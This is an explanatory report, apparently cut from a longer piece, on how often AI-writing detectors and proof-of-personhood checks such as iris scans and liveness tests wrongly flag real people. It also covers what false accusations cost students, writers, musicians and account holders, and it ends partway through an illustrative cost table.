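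| Pangram, 2025 | 0.01% | "tens of millions of documents" | 0 of 1,992 (Jabarian and Imas); about 0.06% for version 3.1 (Isley and colleagues) |
| Pangram 4, 2026 | 0.0041% | a million English web texts | not included in the tests above |

Turnitin, whose software many universities use, gave its false positive rate for documents in THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). The rate applies to documents in which the detector marks more than 20% of the text as AI. Turnitin puts an asterisk beside lower scores. Single sentences are harder to classify, and *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*, a post by Turnitin's chief product officer, Chechitelli, gives a rate of about 4% for them. An honest essay of 50 sentences would therefore have two marked as AI on average, though the essay as a whole would not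 count as a false positive.

The other claims come from Pangram. Spero's *What happens when an AI detector makes a mistake?* (2025) gives the company's false positive rate as 1 in 10,000 and says the detector is most reliable on full sentences and texts of more than a few hundred words. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* reports that Turnitin's latest figure is 0.51% and GPTZero's is 1%. Pangram has an interest in a high figure for GPTZero, its rival, and says GPTZero flagged 2.01% of human texts in Pangram's own test, nearly three times the rate that Jabarian and Imas found.

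To show with 95% confidence that a detector flags at most 1 in 10,000 human texts, a test needs about 30,000 texts with no errors, by the rule of three explained in the last section. It needs about 47,000 if there is one error and about 63,000 if there are two.

Most independent tests are far smaller. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram flagged none of 1,992 human texts, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to 0.15%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts, which is consistent with a rate of up to 1.5%. These results are consistent with the vendor's claim, but also with much higher false-positive rates. A detector that flagged one human text in 2,000, five times the advertised rate, would still have a 37% chance of making no errors on 1,992 texts.

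The admissions essays are a sharper test. In the three early cycles, Pangram flagged at least one essay from about 0.3% of applicants. Each applicant wrote five, so it flagged about 0.06% of essays, or six in 10,000. That is very low by 2023 standards but about six times the advertised rate, on the kind of prose for which Pangram says it is most reliable. However, the estimate rests on only about ten flagged applicants, and Spero's claim may describe a different version of the model.

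Pangram claims that its newest model makes one error in about 24,000 documents, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* describes the test set as a million English samples from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The claimed rate implies about 41 errors, which puts the true rate on such pages between about 0.003% and 0.006%. The sample is large enough to support the claim for web pages, but even a larger sample of them would not show how the model treats student essays.

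Readers can also mistake a false positive rate for the chance that a flagged text is human. veryfineprint, who runs a community for romance readers, interprets "1 in 10,000" this way in the post *Scanning for Pangram errors*. If 1% of books were AI-written, about one in 100 flagged books would be human-written, a hundred times as many as the post implies.

### What can raise the rate

Detectors flag a larger share of short human texts by chance, because they average scores over fewer words. If the words' scores vary independently, the random error in their average shrinks with the square root of the number of words, so it is four times as large in a 50-word review as in an 800-word essay. Turnitin raised its minimum length from 150 to 300 words after customers complained about false positives. Forms and documents with many short paragraphs can also give invalid results, according to UW-Superior's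 *Canvas* guide for teachers.

Detectors usually judge a sentence together with its neighbours, so a flagged sentence is weak evidence about who wrote it. In the small trials that *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes, Pangram 4.1 put identical sentences in different categories when the text around them changed.

Unfamiliar or formulaic genres also cause errors. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a study in which literature reviews were especially prone to false positives, probably because their formal style resembles AI writing. It also cites false positive rates of up to about 8% for some kinds of medical journal. These studies date from 2023, so current detectors may do better, but a school that sets unusual assignments can find out only by testing them on its own older coursework.

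AI editing has a much larger effect. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses an experiment on letters to a dermatology journal. Detectors classed 97% to 100% of the original letters as human, but flagged 75% to 85% after ChatGPT had polished them. Only 15% to 25% were high-confidence flags. *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”* (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025) adds that this happened regardless of the letter writers' language background.

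*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with newer detectors. Neither Pangram 3.2 nor GPTZero flagged any of 306 research-paper abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the abstracts to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Gemini was asked to rewrite the text rather than correct its grammar, so a student who uses AI only to fix commas would probably face a lower risk of being flagged.

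Whether a flag on AI-polished human writing is a false positive depends on whether the rules allow polishing. If they do, a detector can be more likely to flag a student who polishes openly than one who disguises AI-written work. When Karr and colleagues ran their AI-written abstracts through software that disguises AI writing, both detectors flagged at most 4% of the results. Pangram says that version 4 labels only 0.01% of AI-polished human writing as fully AI, because it has a separate label for AI assistance. The separate label helps only if teachers treat the two labels differently.

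The choice of editing tool also affects detector scores. In *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, GPTZero gave human abstracts improved by Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro an average score of 56%, compared with 20% for those improved by OpenAI's o1. Students who get the same help from different tools could therefore face very different risks of being flagged.

People who read a lot of AI prose may also start to write like it, and tests on old essays would not reveal this. The effect is hard to measure in recent writing because nobody knows how much of it was written with AI. In a study by Karr and colleagues, Pangram flagged 15% of unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 9%, but these are not false positive rates, since some of the abstracts may have been written with AI.

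Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 24% of those in political science, but only 2% in chemistry. Karr and colleagues advise schools to expect higher rates outside the sciences. Yet Pangram flagged none of the 152 theology and political science abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so the ordinary style of those fields cannot explain rates near 25%. Either scholars in those fields now use AI more often than chemists do, or their own writing has come to resemble AI text. To find out which, researchers would need new writing from people they had watched work without AI.

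## How often do proof-of-personhood checks reject real people?

An iris scan that compares both eyes should very rarely match a new user to someone already enrolled, even among tens of millions of people. Real people probably fail more often because a camera check rejects their face or because they cannot enrol at all, but there are far fewer measurements of those failures.

Because proof of personhood puts the burden on users, everyone takes the test, and the site treats anyone who fails as a machine or as a duplicate of an existing user. Suppose a platform with 990,000 people and 10,000 agents requires such a test, and every agent fails it along with 2% of the people. The platform then shuts out 19,800 people, and only 34% of the accounts it rejects are agents. (Platforms such as X, which test only accounts they have already flagged, shut out fewer.)

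A proof-of-personhood check can reject a real person in three ways: they are unable to enrol, they fail the liveness check, or the system mistakes them for someone who has already enrolled. The third is the easiest to describe mathematically.

### Mistaken for someone already enrolled

World, a project of Sam Altman's company Tools for Humanity, issues a credential called World ID. Users can take a selfie, submit a government ID or have an "Orb" scan their irises, and each company that accepts World ID chooses which to require, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Eightco (2026), an investor in the project, reports that more than 18 million people had verified themselves at an Orb by July 2026.

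To stop anyone from enrolling twice, World has to compare each newcomer's irises with those of everybody already enrolled. The false match rate (*p*) is the chance that a comparison between two different people produces a match. The *i*-th person to enrol goes through *i* − 1 comparisons, so if these are independent:

chance of a wrongful rejection = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*i* − 1)

If *p*, the chance of a false match in one comparison, is one in a million, a new applicant's chance of being wrongly matched to an existing member is about 1% with 10,000 people enrolled, 10% with 100,000 and 63% with a million. This rate rises with every new member, unlike a text classifier's false positive rate, which does not depend on how many people use it. The same scanner would be excellent for unlocking a phone, which takes only one comparison.

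Small schemes can therefore manage with a much less accurate scanner. *Janus* (EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues, 2023) describes a system designed for the International Committee of the Red Cross, which needs to stop people from registering twice for the same aid. A typical programme has 1,000 to 10,000 recipients. With a false match rate of one in a million, a programme of 1,000 would probably refuse nobody by mistake, while a programme of 10,000 would refuse about 50 people. Even that may be too many, because the Red Cross does not want to turn away anyone eligible.

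### One eye or two

World considered two rules for using both eyes to detect duplicates. Under the either-eye rule, a newcomer counts as a duplicate if either iris matches the same eye of someone enrolled, while the both-eyes rule requires both irises to match the same person's. If the false match rate for one eye is *p* and errors in the two eyes are independent, the either-eye rule raises the rate to roughly 2*p* and the both-eyes rule reduces it to *p*².

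The rules have the opposite effect on false non-matches, in which the system fails to recognise an eye it has already enrolled. If this happens at rate *q* per eye, a cheat who tries to enrol again gets past the either-eye rule only when the system misses both eyes, with probability *q*². Missing one eye is enough under the both-eyes rule, which raises the probability to about 2*q*.

WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, part of a copy of World's white paper, applies both rules to three sets of single-eye error rates. World's own cautious early estimate was a false match rate of one in a million and a false non-match rate of 0.5%. The Cambridge computer scientist John Daugman had published rates of about one in nine million and 0.014%. An algorithm by the Japanese company NEC had rates of one in 100 million and 4.5%. The table shows what follows from these figures:

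| | Cautious estimate | Daugman | NEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either eye: risk to a newcomer with a million enrolled | 86% | 20% | 2% |
| Both eyes: risk to a newcomer with a billion enrolled | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.00001% |
| Both eyes: people wrongly rejected on the way to a billion | 500,000 | 6,000 | 50 |
| Either eye: returning cheats who get through | 0.0025% | 0.000002% | 0.2% |
| Both eyes: returning cheats who get through | 1% | 0.03% | 9% |

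WorldDAO concludes that the either-eye rule fails at a few million users, and that a scheme for billions has to require both eyes to match. On the cautious estimate, the billionth person would then have only a 0.1% risk of being wrongly rejected, but the expected number of wrongful rejections by then is about *p*²*N*²/2 for *N* enrolments, or 500,000. At World's current size of about 18 million, the same estimate gives a risk of one in 56,000 for the next person and about 160 wrongful rejections so far. World says its algorithm already performs about as well as Daugman's figures, which would mean two wrongful rejections so far, but this is the company's assessment of its own system.

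The trade-off is that the both-eyes rule lets more duplicates through. If a million people tried to enrol a second time, the cautious system would accept about 10,000 of them under that rule, compared with 25 under the either-eye rule. This share does not grow with the database, because the system can catch a cheat only by matching their own earlier record. Repeated attempts do improve a cheat's chances. Someone with an independent 1% chance each time has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 tries, so the scheme has to limit attempts.

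The table may overstate the difference between the two rules in how many cheats get through. A blink or sudden movement often spoils the images of both eyes, so the misses are unlikely to be independent. If they always occurred together, 0.5% of cheats would get through under either rule.

A "duplicate" verdict also becomes less reliable as the scheme grows. If one applicant in 1,000 is trying to enroll again, the cautious estimate and the both-eyes rule imply that 98% of rejections are correct when 18 million people have enrolled. With a billion enrolled, half of the rejected applicants are honest.

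### Do irises differ enough?

Daugman, in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, compares this kind of search to the birthday problem. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, because the group contains 253 pairs. Likewise, *N* people form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, each of which could produce a false match. If each pair has probability *p* of falsely matching, at least one false match becomes more likely than not when *N* reaches about √(1.386/*p*).

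A good face recognition system, with a false match rate of one in 1,000, has about a 50% chance of falsely matching at least one pair of people in a group of 38. At a rate of one in a million, the group can grow to 1,177 people before the chance is that high. Avoiding every false match in a group is a much stricter standard than avoiding one for a newcomer, whose risk at the lower rate is only about 0.1% when 1,177 people have enrolled. An operator who wants no false matches anywhere in a population of 1.2 billion needs a false match rate of about one in 10¹⁸.

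Daugman argues that irises are random enough to keep false match rates very low. The software turns each iris into a code of 2,048 bits. Neighbouring bits are correlated, so the code has only as much randomness as about 245 coin tosses. Codes from two different eyes disagree on about half their bits, just as about half of a long run of tosses come up heads. The system declares a match when the share of bits that disagree is below a threshold, and 245 tosses hardly ever produce fewer than 30% heads. Lowering the threshold by one percentage point cuts the false match rate by a factor of six to ten.

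The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested these predictions, in one case with 1.2 trillion comparisons:

| Share of bits that may disagree | Predicted false match rate | Rate measured by NIST |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 33% | 1 in 3.1 million | 1 in 3.4 million |
| 30% | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in 2 billion |
| 28% | 1 in 92 billion | 1 in 40 billion |

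For the largest test, NIST compared two populations who lived far apart, so that nobody could be in both. A person enrolled under two names looks like a false match. In a dataset of 10,000 people, one such person would make the false match rate appear to be at least one in 50 million, however good the system was.

At a threshold of 29%, the false-match rate is about one in 10¹⁰ for one eye and one in 10²⁰ for both. Daugman concludes that even one false match among 12 billion people would be unlikely. His formula gives a probability of about 50%, but the risk to any particular person would be roughly one in eight billion.

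The randomness of irises varies between ethnic groups, from about 225 to 265 bits, and was 228 bits in a West African database. Daugman's figures for how many people can enrol at a threshold of 28% imply that the single-eye false match rate is nearly 60 times as high at 225 bits as at 265. Requiring both eyes would raise the ratio to over 3,000, but both rates would then be negligible, so the difference matters more in schemes that use one eye or a looser threshold.

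A low false match rate is useful only if the system still recognises people it has enrolled. In *IREX IX Part One*, Quinn, Grother and Matey (2018) tested 46 iris recognition algorithms for NIST on about 700,000 images collected in the field. When the best algorithm searched a database of 160,000 people using both eyes, it wrongly matched one newcomer in 1,000 and missed one enrolled person in 150. At the same false match rate per comparison, it would wrongly match 6% of newcomers if ten million people were enrolled, and nearly all of them if a billion were.

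A stricter threshold would prevent this. According to Daugman, an operator can cut the false match rate by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 while less than doubling the false non-match rate. If that holds for the algorithm in the NIST test, a newcomer's risk of a false match with a billion people enrolled would fall below 0.1%, and the system would miss at most one in 75 people trying to enroll again.

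India's Aadhaar identity programme has had to use biometrics to tell over a billion people apart. Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, assumes that this type of technology has an error rate between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Even at the lower rate, a new iris would match 10,000 others in a database of a billion, so Aadhaar combines two irises with ten fingerprints. Ford's rates do not measure how many people Aadhaar has wrongly refused. At a threshold of 30%, the rate NIST measured would produce an average of half a false match per new iris.

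### When the camera will not accept a face

These figures cover only images that a camera has already captured, so they exclude people who never reach that stage, including those who fail a liveness check. Some liveness checks ask the user to blink, smile or turn their head. Others analyse the image itself, for example how light from the screen reflects off the face.

In the best laboratory result, an iProov product that uses reflected light wrongly rejected 0.14% of attempts in a 2024 certification test, according to *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026). At that rate, a platform with a million people would have 1,400 failures if everyone tried once. The rate is about 80 times the cautious estimate of a newcomer's risk of a false match on World, although the two figures come from different systems.

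As with behaviour detectors and keyboard users, a low average failure rate can hide a group of people who always fail, such as those who cannot make a required movement. If one person in 1,000 could never pass and everyone else failed 0.04% of the time, the overall rate would also be 0.14%. Trying again would help only the people who can pass, and fewer than one in a million of them would fail twice in a row if the failures were independent. The iProov certificate gives no separate results for people with facial differences.

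Acid attack survivors in India went to the Supreme Court because they could not open bank accounts or buy SIM cards. They had identity documents and could appear live on screen, but an online check required them to blink, which their eye injuries made impossible. On 30 April 2025 the court directed the Reserve Bank of India to require other ways of confirming that a customer is present. The bank changed its rules that August, and by January 2026 another regulator was telling housing finance companies to comply. The ruling shows that a blink test can exclude people completely, but it does not estimate how many people are excluded.

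Evidence from everyday use is thin. In late 2024 the campaign group Face Equality International surveyed adults with facial differences and received 60 usable responses. Among those who had tried each technology, the following shares said that it worked only sometimes, occasionally or never:

| Technology | Share reporting frequent trouble |
|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone by face | 38% |
| Secure apps, including banking | 46% |
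| Passport e-gates | 58% |

These figures are shares of people who often have trouble, so they cannot be compared with iProov's 0.14%, which is a share of attempts. The respondents also chose to take part, and many could not have known whether the liveness check or the face matching had failed. One respondent, who has a small, receding jaw, never reached either step because a new phone kept prompting them to raise their chin. They gave up and unlocked it another way.

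Design choices can remove some of these failures. Apple lets people who cannot move their head hold still while they set up Face ID. It also lets owners turn off the requirement to look at the screen with open eyes, although this removes a safeguard. X accepts Face ID as proof of a human, so a user with these settings could presumably pass X's check but might fail one that a site had built for itself. One survey participant had this problem with their bank. Their phone recognised them reliably, but the bank required a separate registration and then could not recognise them, so they could not transfer money.

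### People who cannot enrol

Some people lack the physical feature that a biometric check scans. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) points out that not everyone has an iris, and that biometric errors can exclude people permanently because they can't change the feature being scanned. Ford notes that manual work wears away fingerprints. People also lose hands and eyes in accidents and wars.

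The both-eyes rule doesn't protect a person with one usable eye if the scheme compares only that eye, because a single false match is then enough to reject them. At Daugman's older false-match rate of about one in nine million, with 18 million people enrolled, they would have an 86% chance of being wrongly rejected, while somebody with two usable eyes would have almost none. A stricter threshold for single eyes could lower this risk, but the scheme would then miss more duplicates.

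Document-based schemes exclude different people. EdalatNejad and colleagues explain that refugees often lose their papers as they flee, and that some governments refuse to issue papers to certain groups. Regulators can also ban a scheme from a whole country. In November 2025, Thailand's data protection authorities ordered World to delete over 1.2 million iris records and stop operating there, according to DL News' *Sam Altman deepens World's ties with Tinder, Zoom to fight bots*.

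Even a small rate of failed enrolment would exclude more people than false matches would. If one person in 1,000 could not enrol, a scheme meant to cover a billion people would leave out a million, twice as many as the both-eyes rule would wrongly reject on World's cautious estimate.

### CAPTCHAs

The CAPTCHA is the older test of this kind. It requires every visitor to solve a puzzle, such as picking out the pictures with traffic lights, and treats anyone who fails as a machine. People fail these puzzles for reasons such as poor eyesight and ambiguous pictures.

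The puzzles have also become worse at stopping machines. Adler and colleagues say that AI can now solve CAPTCHAs, and they consider the tests inadequate against sophisticated systems. If 10% of people and 10% of agents fail a puzzle, the likelihood ratio of a failure is 1, so failing provides no evidence that the visitor is a machine. If agents fail less often than people, a failure is evidence that the visitor is human.

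Most large providers have replaced the puzzles with "silent" CAPTCHAs that require no action from the user, according to WorldDAO's *World ID*. These are behaviour detectors, and they are likely to make the same kinds of mistakes about keyboard users and people with privacy tools.

### Personhood credentials and Ford's objections

Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials that would not depend on any single test. Each issuer would give a person at most one credential, and nobody could trace how the holder uses it, even if the issuer and the websites shared their records.

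To protect privacy, the credential gives its holder a different pseudonym on each forum, and always the same one on any given forum. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything more, shows that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential. The forum can therefore ban a rule-breaker and refuse them a second account without learning who they are. A mistaken ban is also harder to escape, because an innocent user cannot open a new account.

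Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that a person whom one cannot enrol could try another. One issuer might rely on tax numbers and another on biometrics. If three issuers each excluded 2% of people independently, only eight people in a million would have no credential. In practice the exclusions would overlap, since a refugee without papers may also live far from the nearest scanner. Having several issuers would again allow duplicates, because one person could obtain a credential from each. Adler and colleagues accept this because they consider a handful of identities per person a much smaller problem than thousands.

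Ford's paper came out four years before this proposal, but its objections apply to the methods an issuer would use to decide who is a person. If the issuer relies on identity documents, a fraudster may need to deceive or bribe only one official to get a second identity, and homeless and stateless people may be unable to get documents at all. In biometric schemes, anyone who controls a registration device could enrol people who do not exist. These schemes also need a searchable record of everyone's biometrics, and people cannot change their irises after a leak.

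The cryptography in the credentials proposal hides what people do with a credential after they receive it, but it does not make the issuer's first decision more accurate or prevent an official from taking a bribe. Newer systems reduce the danger of a leak. World's published protocol, for instance, splits the iris data into shares held by different parties, who search it together without any of them seeing the whole.

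Ford's alternative is the "pseudonym party". People gather at events held at the same time in many places, and the organisers close the doors at a fixed moment. People leave one by one, and each receives a single anonymous token, valid until the next event. Nobody can collect two tokens, because nobody can be in two places at once. The organisers need no documents or biometrics.

This eliminates false matches, but anyone who is ill, at work or in prison on the day goes without a token until the next event. If 5% of people missed each event, the scheme would exclude far more people at any given time than World's would through false matches. Their exclusion would be temporary, whereas a person without a usable iris would be permanently excluded from an iris scheme.

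### Who is using the credential now?

A credential shows only that somebody once enrolled. The holder may since have sold it, had it stolen or given it to an AI agent. DL News reported that World offers a tool, AgentKit, that lets verified people delegate their credentials to agents. A delegated credential shows a site that a real person authorised a purchase or booking, so the agent is meant to pass the check.

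The credential can still limit the number of automated accounts. If a site allows one account per credential, a person who lends theirs to an agent gets one automated account instead of 10,000. This may be enough for a site that wants to prevent mass sign-ups, but not for a survey company that needs a human to answer the questions.

To find out who is present, a site has to check the holder again. World's white paper describes two ways. The holder's phone can compare a selfie with the picture the Orb took, or the holder can return to an Orb for another iris scan. The paper recommends the phone only when little is at stake, because a cheat who controls the phone may be able to tamper with its software or camera. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a newer World design, still a draft, that moves the comparison to secure hardware in the cloud.

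A repeat check compares the user with only one stored record, so its error rate does not rise as the scheme grows. But each check is another chance for the user to be wrongly rejected. The best algorithm in NIST's one-to-one iris test rejected one genuine pair of eyes in 175 at a false match rate of one in 100,000. At that rejection rate, a person who verified once a week would have a 26% chance of at least one rejection in a year, if the errors were independent. A second scan would usually succeed, except for people whose eyes or faces have changed since they enrolled. One respondent in the Face Equality International survey said their iPhone generally recognised them but had trouble at different stages of healing.

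## What does a false accusation cost the person accused?

A falsely accused student may face an awkward conversation, six months of waiting or a six-figure legal bill. The more serious outcomes are rare, but they can account for much of the total harm.

### How many people are falsely accused?

Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) estimates that the detector could have wrongly labelled about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted to Turnitin in 2022, if it had existed then. The estimate is based on Turnitin's claimed false positive rate of 1%.

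The figure of 750 falsely flagged papers is in some ways an upper bound. Turnitin claims a false positive rate under 1%, and its later figure of 0.51% would give about 380 papers. The calculation also treats every paper as human-written, which was nearly true in 2022. If AI had written a fifth of them, a 1% rate would give 600 false flags. Teachers would probably not have acted on every flag, either.

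In other ways, the 750 is a lower bound. Turnitin's rate leaves out low scores, so teachers who act on those will accuse more people. The rate could also be higher on Vanderbilt's assignments than on Turnitin's test texts. Some teachers also accuse students because of another detector or a hunch, and the 750 doesn't include those accusations.

Counts of real cases are also hard to interpret. According to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated". It said that it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation, and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

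These figures are inconsistent. If a quarter of 6,000 referrals ended in dismissal and the rest in a confirmed breach, AI would have to account for at least 87% of the breaches. Either the documents do overstate the total, or many AI cases ended some other way. The university says it immediately dismissed any case that rested only on Turnitin's detector, and it may not have counted those cases in the quarter that were dismissed.

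Even an exact count of dismissed cases would differ from the number of false accusations, because it would include students who used AI but left too little evidence and exclude innocent students whom the university found guilty.

### Students

Madeleine, a nursing student at ACU, was on her final placement and applying for jobs when the university accused her of using AI. The university took six months to clear her, and until then her transcript showed "results withheld". She believes this is partly why she missed out on a graduate position, which most nursing employers expect. The university's decision to clear her is good evidence that the accusation was false, but her belief about the job is harder to check.

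A paramedic student at Australian Catholic University gave the university dozens of pages of evidence after Turnitin marked 84% of an essay as AI-written. When the student asked what other evidence the university had, it sent back the same essay without the highlighting. The university eventually cleared the student. Its integrity officers had asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice it says it has ended.

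Australian Catholic University's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* told staff not to use Turnitin's score as the only evidence for an allegation. The documents that Bergin obtained suggest that the university regularly relied on the score alone anyway. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

Orion Newby's case has a much fuller public record because it went to court. In November 2024 Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, handed in a history essay he had worked on with a tutor from a university programme that supports autistic students. The professor gave it a zero and reported him, partly because Turnitin scored the essay as 100% AI-generated. Newby's parents tried two other detectors, and both gave a 0% chance that AI had written it. The university's integrity officer found Newby responsible, ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop, and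 then rejected his appeal.

Newby's only penalty was a workshop, but he sued because a second finding could have led to expulsion. His mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on legal costs. In January 2026, 14 months after the accusation, a state judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from his record.

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), the judge found that the accusation had no valid basis. She cited an email in which the professor encouraged Newby to contest the finding. Adelphi had also ignored the results from the other two detectors, denied Newby an adviser of his choice, and let the same person decide both the case and the appeal.

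The ruling in Orion Newby's case concerns the university's evidence and procedure, not who wrote the essay, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court found Newby had not used AI. The two favourable detector results do not settle who wrote it either. If each of those detectors missed half of all AI essays, passing both would only cut the odds of AI authorship to about a quarter of what they were. The tutor's involvement is stronger evidence, since a tutor can see an essay being written.

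Other rulings also leave open whether the student used AI. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a University of Houston-Downtown student successfully appealed an F for supposedly AI-generated work. A successful appeal overturns the penalty without proving that the student wrote the work. Losing in court does not prove guilt either. In February 2026, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the University of Minnesota's expulsion of a student who had objected that the evidence included an AI-probability score (Minnesota Lawyer, 2026).

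A fraud accusation can fail even when the AI use is real. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) describes a Dutch student whose thesis contained AI hallucinations. The Council of State cleared the student of fraud, though it ruled against two others. A better detector would not have spared the cleared student a fraud case, because there was no false positive.

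### Writers, musicians and survey workers

An editor can usually reject an article without the hearings and appeals that universities have. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that editors now use imperfect detectors to weed out AI-written submissions, and that some writers say they were falsely accused. Writers worry that a flag could ruin their reputation or lose them work before they can respond.

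A writer's denial is weak evidence on its own, because someone who had used AI would probably deny it too. Drafts and a version history are stronger evidence. But an editor can reject a submission without mentioning the detector, so the writer may never learn that they were suspected of using AI.

Some false positives in music are easy to prove. Boisvert (2026), in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians*, reports that detectors have flagged electronic tracks from the 1980s, decades before today's AI existed. Drum machines, sequencers and altered vocals seem to make a flag more likely. A flagged track may be labeled as AI or removed from a streaming service, and some platforms, such as Bandcamp, ban AI-generated music. Boisvert describes these as risks and does not name an artist who has lost a track or income, so this evidence shows that detectors make mistakes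 but not how much harm those mistakes do to musicians.

A false flag might cost a survey worker only a $2 payment, but workers take many surveys. The Prolific workers in Sehgal and colleagues' study had each made about 1,750 submissions. If a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% had checked all of them, and its errors were independent, it would have falsely flagged 83% of honest workers at least once. If a panel expelled people after one flag, those workers would lose a source of income. They would also struggle to prove their innocence, because a five-minute survey leaves no drafts.

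### Locked accounts

Two moderation errors in 2026 show what can happen when people wrongly lose an account, although neither system was looking for AI agents.

Discord, a chat platform, compares uploaded images with known illegal ones. Because some matches are false, the system is supposed to pause the upload until staff have checked the image. From May 2026 a bug made it suspend the whole account instead, and a second bug kept accounts suspended even after staff had cleared the image (楊, 2026, *Discord出大包...AI誤判近萬人被封鎖 傳Minecraft截圖也不行*, on the Taiwanese news site ETtoday). Discord wrongly suspended about 8,200 accounts in this way, and another 200 in one weekend in July. It has admitted the error and restored them all.

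Many of the images contained grids, such as chessboards and inventories from the game Minecraft. One user said that Discord had permanently suspended their account for child sexual abuse material after they posted a Minecraft screenshot (Dellinger, 2026, *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*). The bugs changed the consequence of a match from a delayed picture to a lost account and an accusation of a serious crime, but they did not make false matches more common.

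In March 2026, a faulty spam filter on X wrongly flagged accounts for about 12 hours. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company had reinstated 99% of them, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb. If the filter had flagged 100,000 accounts, 1,000 would not have been reinstated, though some of those may have belonged to real spammers.

Other X users describe much longer lockouts. One said an account with 249,000 followers had been locked for over four months, and another had sent 23 appeals and was still waiting. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether these suspensions were mistakes. Several users got their accounts back on about the fifth appeal, even after X had told some of them that it could not restore the account. An innocent user who believed that message and stopped appealing would have lost the account for good.

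### Stress and time

Curtis and White (2026), in *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, asked 771 students at two Australian universities whether they had ever faced a formal misconduct investigation, and 22 had. More than half of the 22 recalled extremely severe anxiety, a level that only 2% of the general population reaches. Half recalled severe symptoms of depression. Only three had normal scores for depression, anxiety and stress. Long investigations made the distress worse, and one student temporarily moved back home during a process that lasted about six weeks.

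The sample had only 22 students, so the true share with extremely severe anxiety could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three-quarters. The students were also recalling past feelings. The investigations covered all kinds of misconduct, and some of the students had presumably broken the rules. Innocent people might suffer more than these students because the accusation is unjust, or less because they expect to be cleared.

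Students who haven't been accused also worry about it. In a YouGov poll, 75% of UK students who use AI reported "some level of stress" about being falsely flagged, which can include mild unease, according to FE News' *UK Student AI Use Hits 71% as 75% Face ‘AI Detector Anxiety’* (2026). Studiosity, which sponsored the poll, sells student support and argues that universities should move away from detection. In the Australian part of the survey, 52% of students ranked being falsely accused of cheating among their top three fears about AI, according to Times Higher Education's *AI ‘double-edged sword’ increases anxiety among students*.

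The worry also appears in surveys without that sponsor. In a 2026 survey of UK undergraduates by the higher education think tank HEPI, several students mentioned false accusations in their own words. One described a "constant worry" that their work would trigger a detector, according to The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI*.

*Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (Gaba and De Cristofaro, 2026) covers 3,789 Reddit posts from the two years after ChatGPT's release. Posts about detectors were 13 percentage points more likely to express negative emotion than other posts, and 19 points more likely in student forums. People often post because they are upset, so these figures do not show how the average student feels. Only 204 of the posts came from student forums, and the two human coders agreed only moderately on which posts were negative.

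People who fear being flagged have reason to change how they work. At the University of Melbourne, integrity officers often ask accused students for drafts, notes and editing histories, according to the student magazine Farrago. A student who keeps none of these is at a disadvantage, so it makes sense to save every version of every essay. Some students may also avoid a formal style that they think resembles AI, though this is not always possible. After one accusation, an ACU student asked online how else they were supposed to write a patient's heart rate. These examples don't show how many students have changed their habits.

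### An estimate for a university

The expected harm from false accusations is the number of innocent people flagged, multiplied by the average cost to each:

expected harm = *N*(1 − π)*f* × Σ *p*ₖ(*c*ₖ − *r*ₖ)

*N* is the number of people or papers tested. The sum covers every possible outcome *k* of a false flag, each with probability *p*ₖ and cost *c*ₖ. On average, appeals undo a fraction *r*ₖ of that cost.

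Suppose a university tests 75,000 papers, 10% of them AI-written, with a false positive rate of 1%. The detector then wrongly flags 675 papers. The probabilities and costs below are illustrative assumptions rather than measurements:

| What follows a false flag | Probability | Cost to the student | Restored by appeals, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher drops it | 80% | $0 | $0 |
| An informal meeting, then dropped | 14% | $200 | $0 |
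| A formal investigation that clears the student | 4% | $2,000 | $0 |
| A finding with a minor penalty | 1.5% | $5,000 | $1,500 |
| A delayed degree or expulsion | 0.5% | $50,000 | $15,000 |

The $200 is ten hours at $20 an hour, and the $2,000 includes an allowance for months of stress. Half of appeals succeed, and a successful appeal restores 60% of what the student lost.

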